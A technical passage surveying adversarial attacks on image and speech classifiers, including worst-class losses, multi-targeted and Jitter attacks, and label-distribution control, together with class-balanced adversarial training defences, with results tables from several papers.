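The worst-class loss depends on which images the attack fools, and it barely restricts the labels those images receive. Suppose the "frog" attack changes so that the classifier labels real frogs "deer" and still labels everything else "frog". The attack now fools the classifier on every image, which is a perfect result for the worst-class loss, but 90% of the errors land in "frog" and 10% in "deer". The landing entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for an even spread over ten classes.

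This may be hard to achieve with a universal perturbation, because the same pixel changes have to raise the "frog" logit on most images but lower it, relative to some other logit, on frogs. A generator that takes each image as input could learn to recognise frogs and give them a separate pattern. The worst-class loss might therefore only make the generator add an exception for frogs, the dominant landing class.

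Changing which classes the images land in requires a loss term that depends on the predicted labels. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) uses such a term to train a generator that makes images for copying a classifier. The term averages the class probabilities over a batch and raises the entropy of that average, which makes the batch cover many classes even if each prediction is confident.

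Attackers who want to be able to produce any label could also group images by target label. In the targeted tests in *Decision-BADGE*, a ResNet-20 classified 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images as "horse" when that was the target, but only 10.0% as "ship" when that was the target. Ships make up 10% of the test set, so the "ship" attack seems to have had almost no effect. The average over the ten targets was 70.6%. A worst-target loss could help a single generator that takes the target as an input, but it would not help if each target had its own perturbation, because the objective would again separate into an independent problem for each target.

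### Attackers who accept any error

An attacker who wants as many errors as possible, and knows how often each class will appear, has no reason to give up average success, so the "frog" attack is better for them than the even one. It may also make sense for this attacker to concentrate on weak classes. Tian and colleagues designed Temperature-PGD to show that an attack can use information about vulnerable classes to widen the gap between classes.

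The case for the worst-class loss is stronger when the attacker does not know the class frequencies. If the attack succeeds on a share $s_c$ of class $c$, and that class makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the images, the overall success rate is

$$\sum_c \pi_c s_c\ \ge\ \min_c s_c$$

An attack's overall success rate is therefore at least its worst-class rate, whatever the mix of classes. The even attack succeeds on 80% of images for any mix, while the "frog" attack does better only if frogs make up less than 20% of the images. On a camera that films mostly frogs, the "frog" attack would usually fail. Because the worst-class rate is measured over each class as a whole, the guarantee can still fail if the new images differ from those used in training, for example in lighting or background.

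Someone who cares about one known class should attack that class directly, because a worst-class loss would also work on resistant classes that don't matter to them. The loss is more useful to a tester who wants to know whether one universal perturbation can defeat a classifier across all its classes. The tester could report the worst-class rate beside the average without changing the attack's loss. Training on the worst class would also show whether an untouched class really resists shared perturbations or was missed only because the attack optimized the average.

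Improving the worst case does not always lower average success. In the universal perturbation tests by Wang and colleagues, the min-max attack had a higher average than the ordinary attack in 12 of 16 comparisons on CIFAR-10. Those averages were taken over small groups of images, and three of the four exceptions came with the largest groups. A class-based attack on a full dataset would have to work on many more images at once, so it could well reduce average success more.

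## Spreading an attack over landing classes

When an attack computes a separate perturbation for each image, searching over more wrong classes can strengthen it, but a worst-class loss cannot. Testers run attacks to estimate how many images an attacker could get misclassified within a given perturbation limit. If the attack targets one wrong class and fails, the tester counts the image as robust, even if targeting another class would have succeeded.

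An attack that always targets the runner-up class overstates robustness only on images where that class is out of reach but another is not. If the runner-up is the easiest class to reach on every image, the attack misses no vulnerable images, even if its errors land unevenly across classes. Landing imbalance therefore does not prove that a test overstated robustness.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* tested PGD with two random starts on random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes. PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which some allowed change could cause an error, but on only 92.39% of those where just one of the two wrong classes was reachable. With more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer of them were reachable. A robust classifier leaves few classes within reach, so PGD is least reliable on the most robust classifiers.

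### Trying each wrong class in turn

The paper's remedy, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately for each wrong class $t$ and raises only the gap between that class and the true one:

$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

Any wrong label counts as a success, so the attack as a whole is still untargeted.

The usual margin loss is the largest gap between a wrong class's score and the true class's score, so it follows whichever wrong class is currently ahead. In a linear classifier, each gap is a linear function of the pixels, and gradient steps reach its highest allowed value from any starting point. The largest of several linear functions can have several separate peaks, however, and PGD may climb the wrong one. MultiTargeted maximizes each gap separately, so with $C$ classes, its $C-1$ runs always find an error if one exists. The guarantee extends to any network that is linear within the size limit, and adversarially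 trained networks are often nearly linear there.

The paper compared MultiTargeted with carefully tuned PGD, giving both the same number of gradient steps. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, with 180,000 steps per image, PGD reduced accuracy to 44.51% and MultiTargeted to 44.05%. On a network trained with TRADES, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. On MNIST, PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. The paper attributes this to the MNIST network being far from linear around the test images, which makes extra random starts more useful than extra targets.

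Differences of half a point are small, but the choice of attack can change how two defences compare. On ImageNet, ordinary PGD showed a gap in robustness between a standard ResNet-152 and a version with added "denoising" layers, but the gap disappeared under MultiTargeted.

If each target gets as many steps as an ordinary attack, MultiTargeted takes nine times as much computation with ten classes and 999 times as much with 1,000. A tester can avoid most of this computation by trying only the classes with the highest logits. Two targets were enough to beat PGD with the same amount of computation on three of four CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks.

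### Adding noise to the outputs

Schwinn and colleagues, who had found that attacks on 19 robust networks reached few combinations of source and landing class, wanted a wider search from a single run. Their Jitter loss first rescales the logits, so that the largest has an absolute value of $\alpha$, and applies the softmax:

$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha\,\frac{z}{\max_k |z_k|}\right)$$

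It then measures the Euclidean distance between these probabilities and the correct answer $Y$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, after adding fresh Gaussian noise $n$ at every step:

$$L = \lVert \hat z + n - Y \rVert_2$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, so noise on the other outputs would have no effect on it. The Euclidean distance depends on every output. Working out its gradient shows how the noise acts. Apart from a factor common to all classes, wrong class $k$ gets the weight

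$$\hat z_k\,(\hat z_k + n_k - s)$$

where $s$ is the same for every class. A lucky draw of $n_k$ can put the third-ranked class ahead of the runner-up for one step. But $\hat z_k$ multiplies the whole expression, so a class with almost no probability stays out of the search. For the photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck, and the paper's setting of $\alpha = 10$, the rescaled probability of "truck" is about 0.000003. Jitter therefore spreads the attack over plausible classes and not over all of them.

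Schwinn and colleagues compared Jitter with three other losses, using APGD with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255. The others were cross-entropy, the margin and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes ranked first and third. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged.

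Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 networks. It beat the best of the other losses by 0.03 to 13.8 points, with a median of 0.52. Schwinn and colleagues tuned the amount of noise for each network on 100 images, which may have helped a little. Still, Jitter with 100 steps also beat DLR with 1,000 on every network.

The 13.8-point lead came from a network whose logits were all close to zero. Cross-entropy left it with an accuracy of 52.3%. Rescaling the logits cut this to 18.3%, then using the Euclidean distance cut it to 18.1%, and adding noise cut it to 7.5%. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy therefore came from rescaling, which corrects a numerical weakness, although the noise removed 10.6 points. The paper gives this breakdown for only one network. On a second network, the loss without noise did over 3 points worse than full Jitter and reached fewer combinations of source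 and landing class.

An attack that succeeds more often tends to fill more cells of the matrix anyway, so the wider spread may be partly a result of Jitter's success instead of its cause. Another measurement suggests that the noise does make the attack explore directions that look unpromising near the original image. The straight line from the original image to the attacked one crossed the decision boundary 42% of the way along on average for cross-entropy attacks, and 63% of the way for Jitter attacks.

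### When one gradient overwhelms the other

Trying every class doesn't help much if the attack starts in a bad direction each time. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, traced this problem to the two terms of the margin loss. The loss's gradient is $\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y$, where $r$ is the wrong class with the highest logit. At some pixels the two terms of the gradient have opposite signs, and the larger one determines the gradient's sign.

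Their illustration has one pixel value, which the attack can change by at most 2. The attack raises the value because doing so lowers the true class's logit steeply at first, but the classifier is still right at +2. Lowering the value would raise the wrong class's logit and cause an error at −2, but the attack never lowers it because the true class's logit changes faster at the start.

Margin Decomposition (MD) avoids this by optimizing the margin's two terms separately before combining them. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it either raises $z_r$ alone or lowers $z_y$ alone, switching between the two from one restart to the next. It uses the other 80 steps to optimize the full margin. Both stages begin with very large steps, which shrink to zero. A multi-targeted version (MD-MT) does the same for each wrong class in turn.

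Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under attack for six of them. PGD and MD used 100 steps per image. The multi-targeted attacks used 100 steps per class, or about 1,000 per image.

| Defence | PGD | MD | Each class, margin loss | Each class, DLR | MD-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.74% | 52.61% | 52.53% | 52.51% |
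| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.52% | 44.49% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |

On the first two defences, MD came within about 0.2 points of the multi-targeted attacks with a tenth of the computation. On adversarial interpolation, trying each class with the plain margin loss left accuracy at 66.30%, while a single untargeted MD attack lowered it to 45.07%. Trying each class with MD lowered it by another 7.5 points. The search direction therefore mattered more than the choice of class on this defence, but the choice of class still had an effect. DLR did as well as MD when it tried each class.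 The plain margin loss tried the same classes, so the difference between its result and DLR's must come from DLR's rescaling or from the way APGD sets its steps.

Extra random starts were a poor substitute for spreading the attack over classes. Against PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each (40,000 steps per image), the adversarial interpolation model still classified 70.7% of a sample of 1,000 images correctly.

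Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training method that assigns each wrong class a small, equal share of the target probability. It makes the network respond similarly to all the wrong classes and shrinks their gradients. To test the idea, they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under MD fell slightly, from 44.7% to 44.5%, so the gain under PGD did not reflect real robustness.

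### Rounding errors and mixed losses

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to get the strength of multi-targeted attacks from cheaper ones. Yu and colleagues deal with the rounding errors that distort the cross-entropy gradient when a classifier is very confident. Their loss, T-MIFPE, multiplies the logits by

$$\frac{t^*}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2}}$$

before the softmax. The denominator is the gap between the two highest logits. The attack recomputes $t^*$ at every step to keep the most important part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error.

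This rescaling also changes how widely the attack searches. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 5 and 3. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the runner-up gets 7.4 times the weight of the third class. For these logits $t^*$ is about 1.25, which divides all the logits by four, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. When the top two logits are close together, the scaling factor is large and concentrates the attack on the runner-up instead.

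With 100 steps, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack's result on 14 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoAttack used at least 4,900 steps. On one of the 14, a cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.12%, while T-MIFPE reduced it to 40.12% and AutoAttack to 39.77%. On the other network, which was trained with max-margin training, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy to 47.05% and AutoAttack to 39.76%. Ma and colleagues list max-margin training among the defences with imbalanced gradients, a problem that more exact arithmetic would not solve.

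Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, combine eight losses. They look for a small set of perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$ for each image, so that every loss $f_i$ is high on at least one of them:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\ \min_i\ \max_k\ f_i(\delta_k)$$

They use smooth versions of the inner minimum and maximum, as in the soft worst-class loss, but take the minimum over losses instead of classes.

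On 17 robust networks, with 50 steps and five perturbations per image, the attack's success rate was 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than that of APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. It was within 0.2 points of the best results from eight separate attacks, one per loss, with three fewer runs. About 61% of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 scored well on all eight losses, which suggests that the losses seldom conflict. The losses may also favor the same landing class. An attack can score well on all eight even if every cat image is misclassified as "dog", and Guo and colleagues didn't count landing classes.

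Using different losses one after another takes even less compute. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switched between losses within one run of PGD. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR always gave a stronger attack than either loss alone.

The simplest attack in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) uses cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, and DLR after that. Reversing the order made the attack weaker.

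An improved version, A+, adds a few steps at the start that push each image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely class. These steps raise the true class's logit relative to the tenth-ranked one, so they do not attack the image directly. They seem to work by giving DLR a better starting point. The attack switches to DLR once the tenth-ranked classes stop changing much between steps.

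The table shows accuracy under attack and running time for WideResNet-28-10 networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The targeted attack tries several wrong classes in turn.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | A+ | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28%, 272 s | 68.23%, 276 s | 67.44%, 275 s | 67.29%, 1,938 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06%, 213 s | 39.59%, 216 s | 38.94%, 215 s | 38.81%, 1,241 s |
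| SVHN | 68.27%, 732 s | 66.21%, 739 s | 64.72%, 742 s | 64.02%, 4,965 s |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43%, 648 s | 32.52%, 647 s | 31.40%, 648 s | 31.28%, 3,294 s |

A+ took no longer than the other untargeted attacks and closed most of the accuracy gap between them and the targeted attack, in a fifth to a seventh of the targeted attack's time. Across all 12 networks, A+ left accuracy between 0.01 and 0.70 percentage points higher than the targeted attack. A+ saved less time on four networks where Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attacks five restarts, taking between 53% and 59% of the targeted attack's time.

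These results weaken the case for routinely trying every class. But all 12 networks were WideResNets, and the study didn't include the defences on which Ma and colleagues found the largest errors, so a tester has reason to run the targeted attack as well on an unfamiliar defence. The study also doesn't report landing classes, so it's unclear whether A+ reaches more of them or is better at reaching the usual ones.

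### Choosing how often each label appears

All the attacks so far aim to find more errors. Making the errors look evenly distributed is a separate goal, which a multi-targeted attack does not automatically achieve. When the attack can push an image into several wrong classes, the landing class depends on how it chooses among them. If it tries classes in a fixed order and stops at the first success, the earlier classes get extra errors. If it keeps the result with the highest loss, the image will often land in the runner-up class, as before.

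Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, designed an attack that controls how often inputs land in each class. Someone monitoring a classifier might notice an attack because one label suddenly becomes common. An attacker could avoid this by keeping every label as frequent as before, or could shift the frequencies gradually to mislead a system that learns from them.

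The attack begins by running a targeted attack on the input for every class. A class is *reachable* if the targeted attack can produce it within the size limit. The original class always counts as reachable, because the attacker can leave the input alone. The attack then picks one of the reachable classes at random, using a table of transition probabilities. If $t_{ij}$ is the planned probability of turning class $i$ into class $j$, and $R$ is the set of classes reachable from this input, the actual probability is

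$$t'_{ij}=\frac{t_{ij}}{\sum_{r\in R} t_{ir}}\quad\text{for } j\in R$$

and zero for all other classes.

To find the table, Vadillo and colleagues solve a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. If $p_i$ is the original share of class $i$ and $\tilde p_j$ the desired share of label $j$, the core of the problem is

$$\min_T \sum_i t_{ii}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i t_{ij}=\tilde p_j,\quad \sum_j t_{ij}=1,\quad t_{ij}\ge 0$$

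The constraints produce the desired shares, and minimising the diagonal leaves as few inputs as possible with their original label.

An invented example shows what this can cost the attacker. Take 100 images each of cats, dogs and trucks. The attack can turn any cat into a dog and any dog into a cat. It can turn only 20 of the trucks into dogs and only 10 of the cats into trucks. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible can fool the classifier on every cat, every dog and 20 trucks, or 220 images. But then at most 90 images get the label "truck". To keep all three labels at 100, the attacker has to spare ten of the vulnerable trucks:

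| Source class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Dog | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The label frequencies now look untouched, although 210 of the 300 labels are wrong.

If the attacker used these shares directly as transition probabilities, a cat that can become a truck would do so only 10% of the time, which gives one such cat on average instead of ten. A vulnerable truck would become a dog 10% of the time, which gives two instead of ten. The totals would still be close to 100, but the attack would fool the classifier on only 202 images. A good table therefore has to account for which classes each input can reach.

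Vadillo and colleagues compared four ways of doing this:

- The baseline uses only the original class shares and ignores reachability.
- The capped version discourages any $t_{ij}$ larger than the share of class $i$ that can reach class $j$.
- The reweighted version starts from a table of how often each class is reachable and changes it as little as it can.
- The set-based version chooses separate probabilities for every possible set of reachable classes.

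The set-based version is the most precise in theory, but the number of sets doubles with each added class. With 12 classes, it can need almost 590,000 variables.

The experiments used a classifier of spoken commands with 12 classes, not an image classifier. They used 500 recordings per class to compute each table and another 500 to test it, and covered 100 randomly chosen target distributions. With a targeted version of DeepFool and a distortion limit of 0.05, an attacker with no constraint on the labels could fool the classifier on 87.5% of recordings. The baseline, capped and set-based versions all reached at least 87.2%. The reweighted version came closest to the desired distributions but fooled the classifier on only 79.7%.

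At that limit and above, the three versions that use reachability kept the largest error in any label's share below 0.09, with an average error of about 0.03. This match is fairly loose, because the average share among 12 classes is only 0.083, and a monitor with enough data could still notice the differences. The original, equal shares were easier to reproduce, and all four versions came close.

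None of these methods can find an error that the underlying targeted attack misses. Matching a distribution can lower the unconstrained fooling rate but cannot raise it, so spreading errors evenly over landing classes does not in itself help a tester measure how robust a classifier is. These methods also need as much computation as a full multi-targeted attack, because every input needs a targeted attack for every class. This is manageable with 12 classes but takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000.

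Vadillo and colleagues point out that the method hides the attack only in the overall label frequencies, and that each altered input is as easy to detect as before. They suggest extending the idea to a universal perturbation, where one fixed change would have to produce the whole distribution, but they did not test this.

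## Defences that use the imbalance

Defenders have looked at which classes are easy to attack and which classes attacked images are often misclassified as. They have used this information to change four parts of adversarial training: the objective, the training attacks, the weight on particular pairs of classes, and the labels.

Many of these methods build on TRADES, a version of adversarial training whose loss combines the cross-entropy on the original image with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the classifier's predicted probabilities differ between the original and attacked images. Below, *robust accuracy* means accuracy under attack, and the perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

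### Training on the weakest class

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* minimises the loss of the worst class instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\mid y}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

This is the defender's counterpart to the attacker's worst-class loss. The choice of class matters here even if each image has its own perturbation, because all classes share the classifier's weights $\theta$.

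The paper's method, class focused online learning (CFOL), learns how often to train on each class:

1. Draw a class $y$ with probability $p_y$, then a random training image of that class.
2. Attack the image with PGD and update the classifier on the result.
3. Raise the class's score $w_y$ if the classifier got the attacked image wrong.
4. Turn the scores into new probabilities for the next draw.

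With $L=1$ for an error and 0 otherwise, and $k$ classes, the update is

$$w_y \leftarrow w_y + \eta\,\frac{L}{p_y},\qquad q_y=\frac{e^{w_y}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}},\qquad p_y=\frac{\gamma}{k}+(1-\gamma)\,q_y$$

Dividing by $p_y$ compensates for classes that CFOL seldom draws, so each score rises on average by $\eta$ times the class's error rate. The paper prints a minus sign in the first formula, which would favour the easy classes, but in its experiments CFOL draws the hardest classes most often. The paper sets $\gamma$ to 1/2, so with ten classes, each class gets between 5% and 55% of the draws.

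The table compares CFOL with standard adversarial training under 20-step PGD.

| Dataset | Average, standard | Average, CFOL | Worst class, standard | Worst class, CFOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 50.1% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.2% | 25.2% | 0% | 4.0% |
| STL-10 | 36.9% | 37.6% | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23.5% | 20.2% | 0% | 2.0% |

On CIFAR-10, CFOL raised accuracy on the worst class from about 23% to 32% but lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points. The trade-off was much worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, CFOL correctly classified four more of the worst class's 100 test images, while average accuracy fell by three points.

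The size of the CIFAR-10 gain is also uncertain. Over three training runs, accuracy on the worst class averaged 20.7% with standard training (standard deviation 2.5 points) and 30.8% with CFOL (5.2 points). Part of the gain is available without CFOL, by changing which version of each network is kept. The main comparison used the version with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images. When the researchers selected versions by accuracy on the worst class instead, standard training reached 28.6% on that class and CFOL 32.6%, with nearly equal averages across all classes of 49.1% and 49.4%.

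The class probabilities seem to need continual adjustment. The researchers also trained a network in the standard way, measured its class accuracies and trained again with fixed probabilities that favoured the weak classes. The worst class reached 21.8% or 23.3%, depending on $\gamma$, no better than before.

Worst-class adversarial training, from *WAT*, solves nearly the same problem with the TRADES loss. It trains on every class at once and changes the weight of each class's loss after every epoch, or pass through the training data. If $L_k(f^i)$ is the loss of class $k$ on held-out images after epoch $i$, the weight in epoch $t$ is

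$$w_k^t=\frac{\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i<t}L_k(f^i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i<t}L_j(f^i)\right)}$$

The sum's index starts at zero because the method treats the average loss over all images as an extra class. This doesn't change the worst-case objective, since an average can't exceed the largest class loss, but it keeps some weight on average performance during training. The weights build up over time, so with $\eta = 0.1$, a class whose loss stays 0.5 above another's for 50 epochs ends up with 12 times the other's weight.

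The next table compares WAT with three alternatives on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. FRL, which Xu and colleagues proposed, adjusts class weights and, in the version shown, perturbation sizes. Cost-sensitive learning also weights the loss by class.

| Training | PGD, average | PGD, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 51.7% | 25.2% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
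| FRL | 49.2% | 32.0% | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| Cost-sensitive | 43.3% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 29.2% |
| WAT | 49.1% | 36.6% | 46.0% | 30.1% |

Cost-sensitive learning came within a point of WAT on the worst class under AutoAttack, but its average was almost six points lower. It also had the smallest variance between classes, so ranking the four methods by variance alone would have put it first.

### How much average accuracy to give up

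Both methods have a setting that controls the trade-off. With CFOL, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave an average accuracy of 51.1% and a worst-class accuracy of 27.2%. Compared with standard training over three runs, this kept about two-thirds of the worst-class gain with a third of the drop in average accuracy, although the worst-class figures vary a lot between runs.

In WAT, a larger $\eta$ shifts weight to the weak classes faster, but each further point of worst-class accuracy comes with a larger drop in average accuracy. Under AutoAttack, moving from TRADES to WAT with $\eta = 0.05$ raised worst-class accuracy by 6.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.6. Raising $\eta$ to 0.1 added another 2.0 points on the worst class and lowered the average by another 1.0. Raising it to 0.5 added only 1.0 more on the worst class and lowered the average by another 2.1.

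*WAT* proposes a single score for this trade-off. If $W$ and $A$ are the worst-class and average robust accuracy before the change, and $W'$ and $A'$ are the values after it, then

$$\rho=\frac{W'-W}{W}-\frac{A-A'}{A}$$

WAT scores 0.33 under AutoAttack, from a relative gain of 39% in worst-class accuracy and a relative loss of 5% in average accuracy. The score is misleading when worst-class accuracy starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, under another attack, one version of FRL raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, which is one more correct image, while average accuracy fell from 24.9% to 22.4%. Its score was 0.90, far above any score in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Reporting the two accuracies separately is safer.

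### Changing the training attacks

CFOL and WAT attack every class with the same strength. Sun and colleagues argue that this causes part of the problem, because networks have trouble fitting images that an attack has pushed far past a boundary. Their balance adversarial training stops the attack on each training image when it first succeeds, or after ten PGD steps. Images that are easy to attack therefore receive smaller changes, so on average the method attacks weak source classes less strongly.

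It keeps two versions of each image: $x_a$, the last one that the classifier labels correctly, and $x_b$, the first one that it gets wrong. With $f$ for the classifier's probabilities and $U$ for equal probabilities on all classes, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x_a),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x_b)\big)+\alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\Vert f(x_a)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(U\Vert f(x_b)\big)\Big]$$

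The bracketed terms address landing imbalance by pushing the classifier towards equal probabilities near the boundary, so that no wrong class is much more probable than the others. Since the loss gradient weights wrong classes by their probabilities, attacks should then land more evenly among them.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
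|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.2% | 63.7% | 52.6% | 26.2% |
| Boundary images only ($\alpha=0$) | 85.0% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 26.1% |
| Full method | 87.1% | 74.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

Adapting the attack strength improved accuracy on the worst class for clean images but had no effect on it under PGD. All of the improvement in robust accuracy came with the uniformity terms.

That improvement is open to doubt. For $x_a$, the cross-entropy and uniformity terms together are equivalent to cross-entropy with label smoothing. With $\alpha = 1$ and ten classes, for example, the target is 0.55 for the true class and 0.05 for each of the others. Ma and colleagues found that label smoothing can raise accuracy under PGD without making a network more robust.

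Lee and colleagues later compared five methods in a common setting, with TRADES as the base. CFA gives larger training perturbations to classes with higher current robust accuracy. DAFA, which Lee and colleagues proposed, sets class weights and perturbation sizes from the distances between classes.

| Method | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | 80.7% | 47.6% | 26.5% |
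| CFA | 76.8% | 48.3% | 27.0% |
| Balance adversarial training | 86.7% | 45.9% | 17.6% |
| WAT | 80.4% | 47.0% | 28.8% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

Balance adversarial training had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, both on average and for the worst class. One would expect this if the method trains on attacks that are too weak.

Methods for unequal class sizes often adapt the attack in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues, in *Taming the Long Tail*, give rare classes larger training perturbations to push the boundary away from them. If $K_y$ is the number of images in the most common class divided by the number in class $y$, and $P(j)$ is the share of class $j$ in the training data, the size for class $y$ is

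$$\epsilon_y=\left(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_j P(j)\sqrt{\ln K_j}}\right)\epsilon$$

The average limit over all training images stays at $\epsilon$. For ten classes whose sizes fall steadily by a factor of 50, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a limit of 4/255 for the most common class and about 16/255 for the rarest.

Whether a weak class needs a stronger or weaker training attack may therefore depend on why it is weak. A rare class can gain from a boundary farther from its examples. A class that resembles its neighbours, such as cats in CIFAR-10, may be too close to them for a larger perturbation. Zhang and colleagues also found that robust accuracy fell again when they made $\alpha$ too large.

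### Targeting pairs of classes

A weight on cats treats a cat that becomes a dog in the same way as a cat that becomes a truck. Hou and colleagues, who called an image's most similar wrong classes its hard classes, designed a loss that concentrates on them. Let $\theta_j$ be the angle between an image's features and the prototype of class $j$. With features of fixed length $s$ and prototypes of length 1, the logit of class $j$ is $s\cos\theta_j$. Before the softmax, the method multiplies the logits by

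$$g_y=1-\cos\theta_y+\beta\ \text{ for the true class},\qquad g_j=\cos\theta_j+\beta\ \text{ for a wrong class}$$

Suppose the cosines for a cat image are 0.7 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0 for truck. With the paper's settings of $s=5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the logits are 3.5, 2.5 and 0. Without the factors, training pushes down the dog logit with a weight of 0.26 and the truck logit with a weight of 0.022. With the factors held fixed during the update, the weights are 0.32 and 0.016, so training pushes the dog logit down more strongly and the truck logit less.

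The method also adds a term that keeps each class's probability similar on the original and attacked images. In tests on CIFAR-10, this term accounted for most of the improvement. It alone raised average accuracy under PGD from 54.6% to 58.7%, while the logit factors alone raised it to 56.1% and the two together to 59.6%.

Hou and colleagues report that the share of attacked dogs classified as cats fell from over 40% in a network without adversarial training to 30.6%. Because the first network had no adversarial training, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the pair weights. The published comparisons with other defences give only average accuracy, so it is unclear whether cats and dogs gained more than other classes.

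Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, use the attack confusion matrix more directly. Every ten epochs, they attack part of the training data and record where the errors land. They then give each ordered pair of source class $i$ and landing class $j$ a score:

$$G_{ij}=P_{ij}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_j}{n_{\max}}}\;A_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images from class $i$ that are classified as class $j$, $n_j$ is the number of training images in class $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is larger when the two classes' attacked images have similar features. The square root gives more weight to errors in which images are misclassified as common classes. If a rare class's images are misclassified equally often as the most common class and as a class one-fiftieth its size, the pair with the most common class scores about seven times as high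 when the feature distances are equal.

The method keeps the three highest-scoring landing classes for each source class and rescales their scores. On attacked images of class $i$, it adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}\,\max(0,\ m-z_i+z_j)$$

which is zero once the true class leads each selected class by at least $m$. Because $G_{ij}$ and $G_{ji}$ can differ, the penalty can correct a one-way pair. The full method also corrects for class frequency, uses the perturbation sizes of Zhang and colleagues, and gives vulnerable source classes more weight.

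On a long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, the method raised a ResNet's robust accuracy on the eight rarest classes from 16.7% with TRADES to 27.1%. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the three parts that respond to robust errors, this accuracy fell to 22.3%, so over half of the gain remained. Removing only the pair penalty lowered it to 24.6%, a drop of about 2.5 points.

### Changing the labels

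In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) give the network extra outputs for the transformations applied to an image, such as an attack, without changing the class weights. For an attacked image of a dog, the target is 0.97 for "dog" and 0.03 for the attack. This is meant to help the network distinguish the content of an image from the changes made to it.

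They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without the extra labels and tested both versions with 40-step PGD, with perturbations limited to 0.03 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. With the labels, the average error under attack fell from 70.3% to 32.7%, but the standard deviation between classes fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points. On clean images, the standard deviation fell from 17.8 to 16.8 points. The labels appeared to help most classes but did little to narrow the gaps between them.

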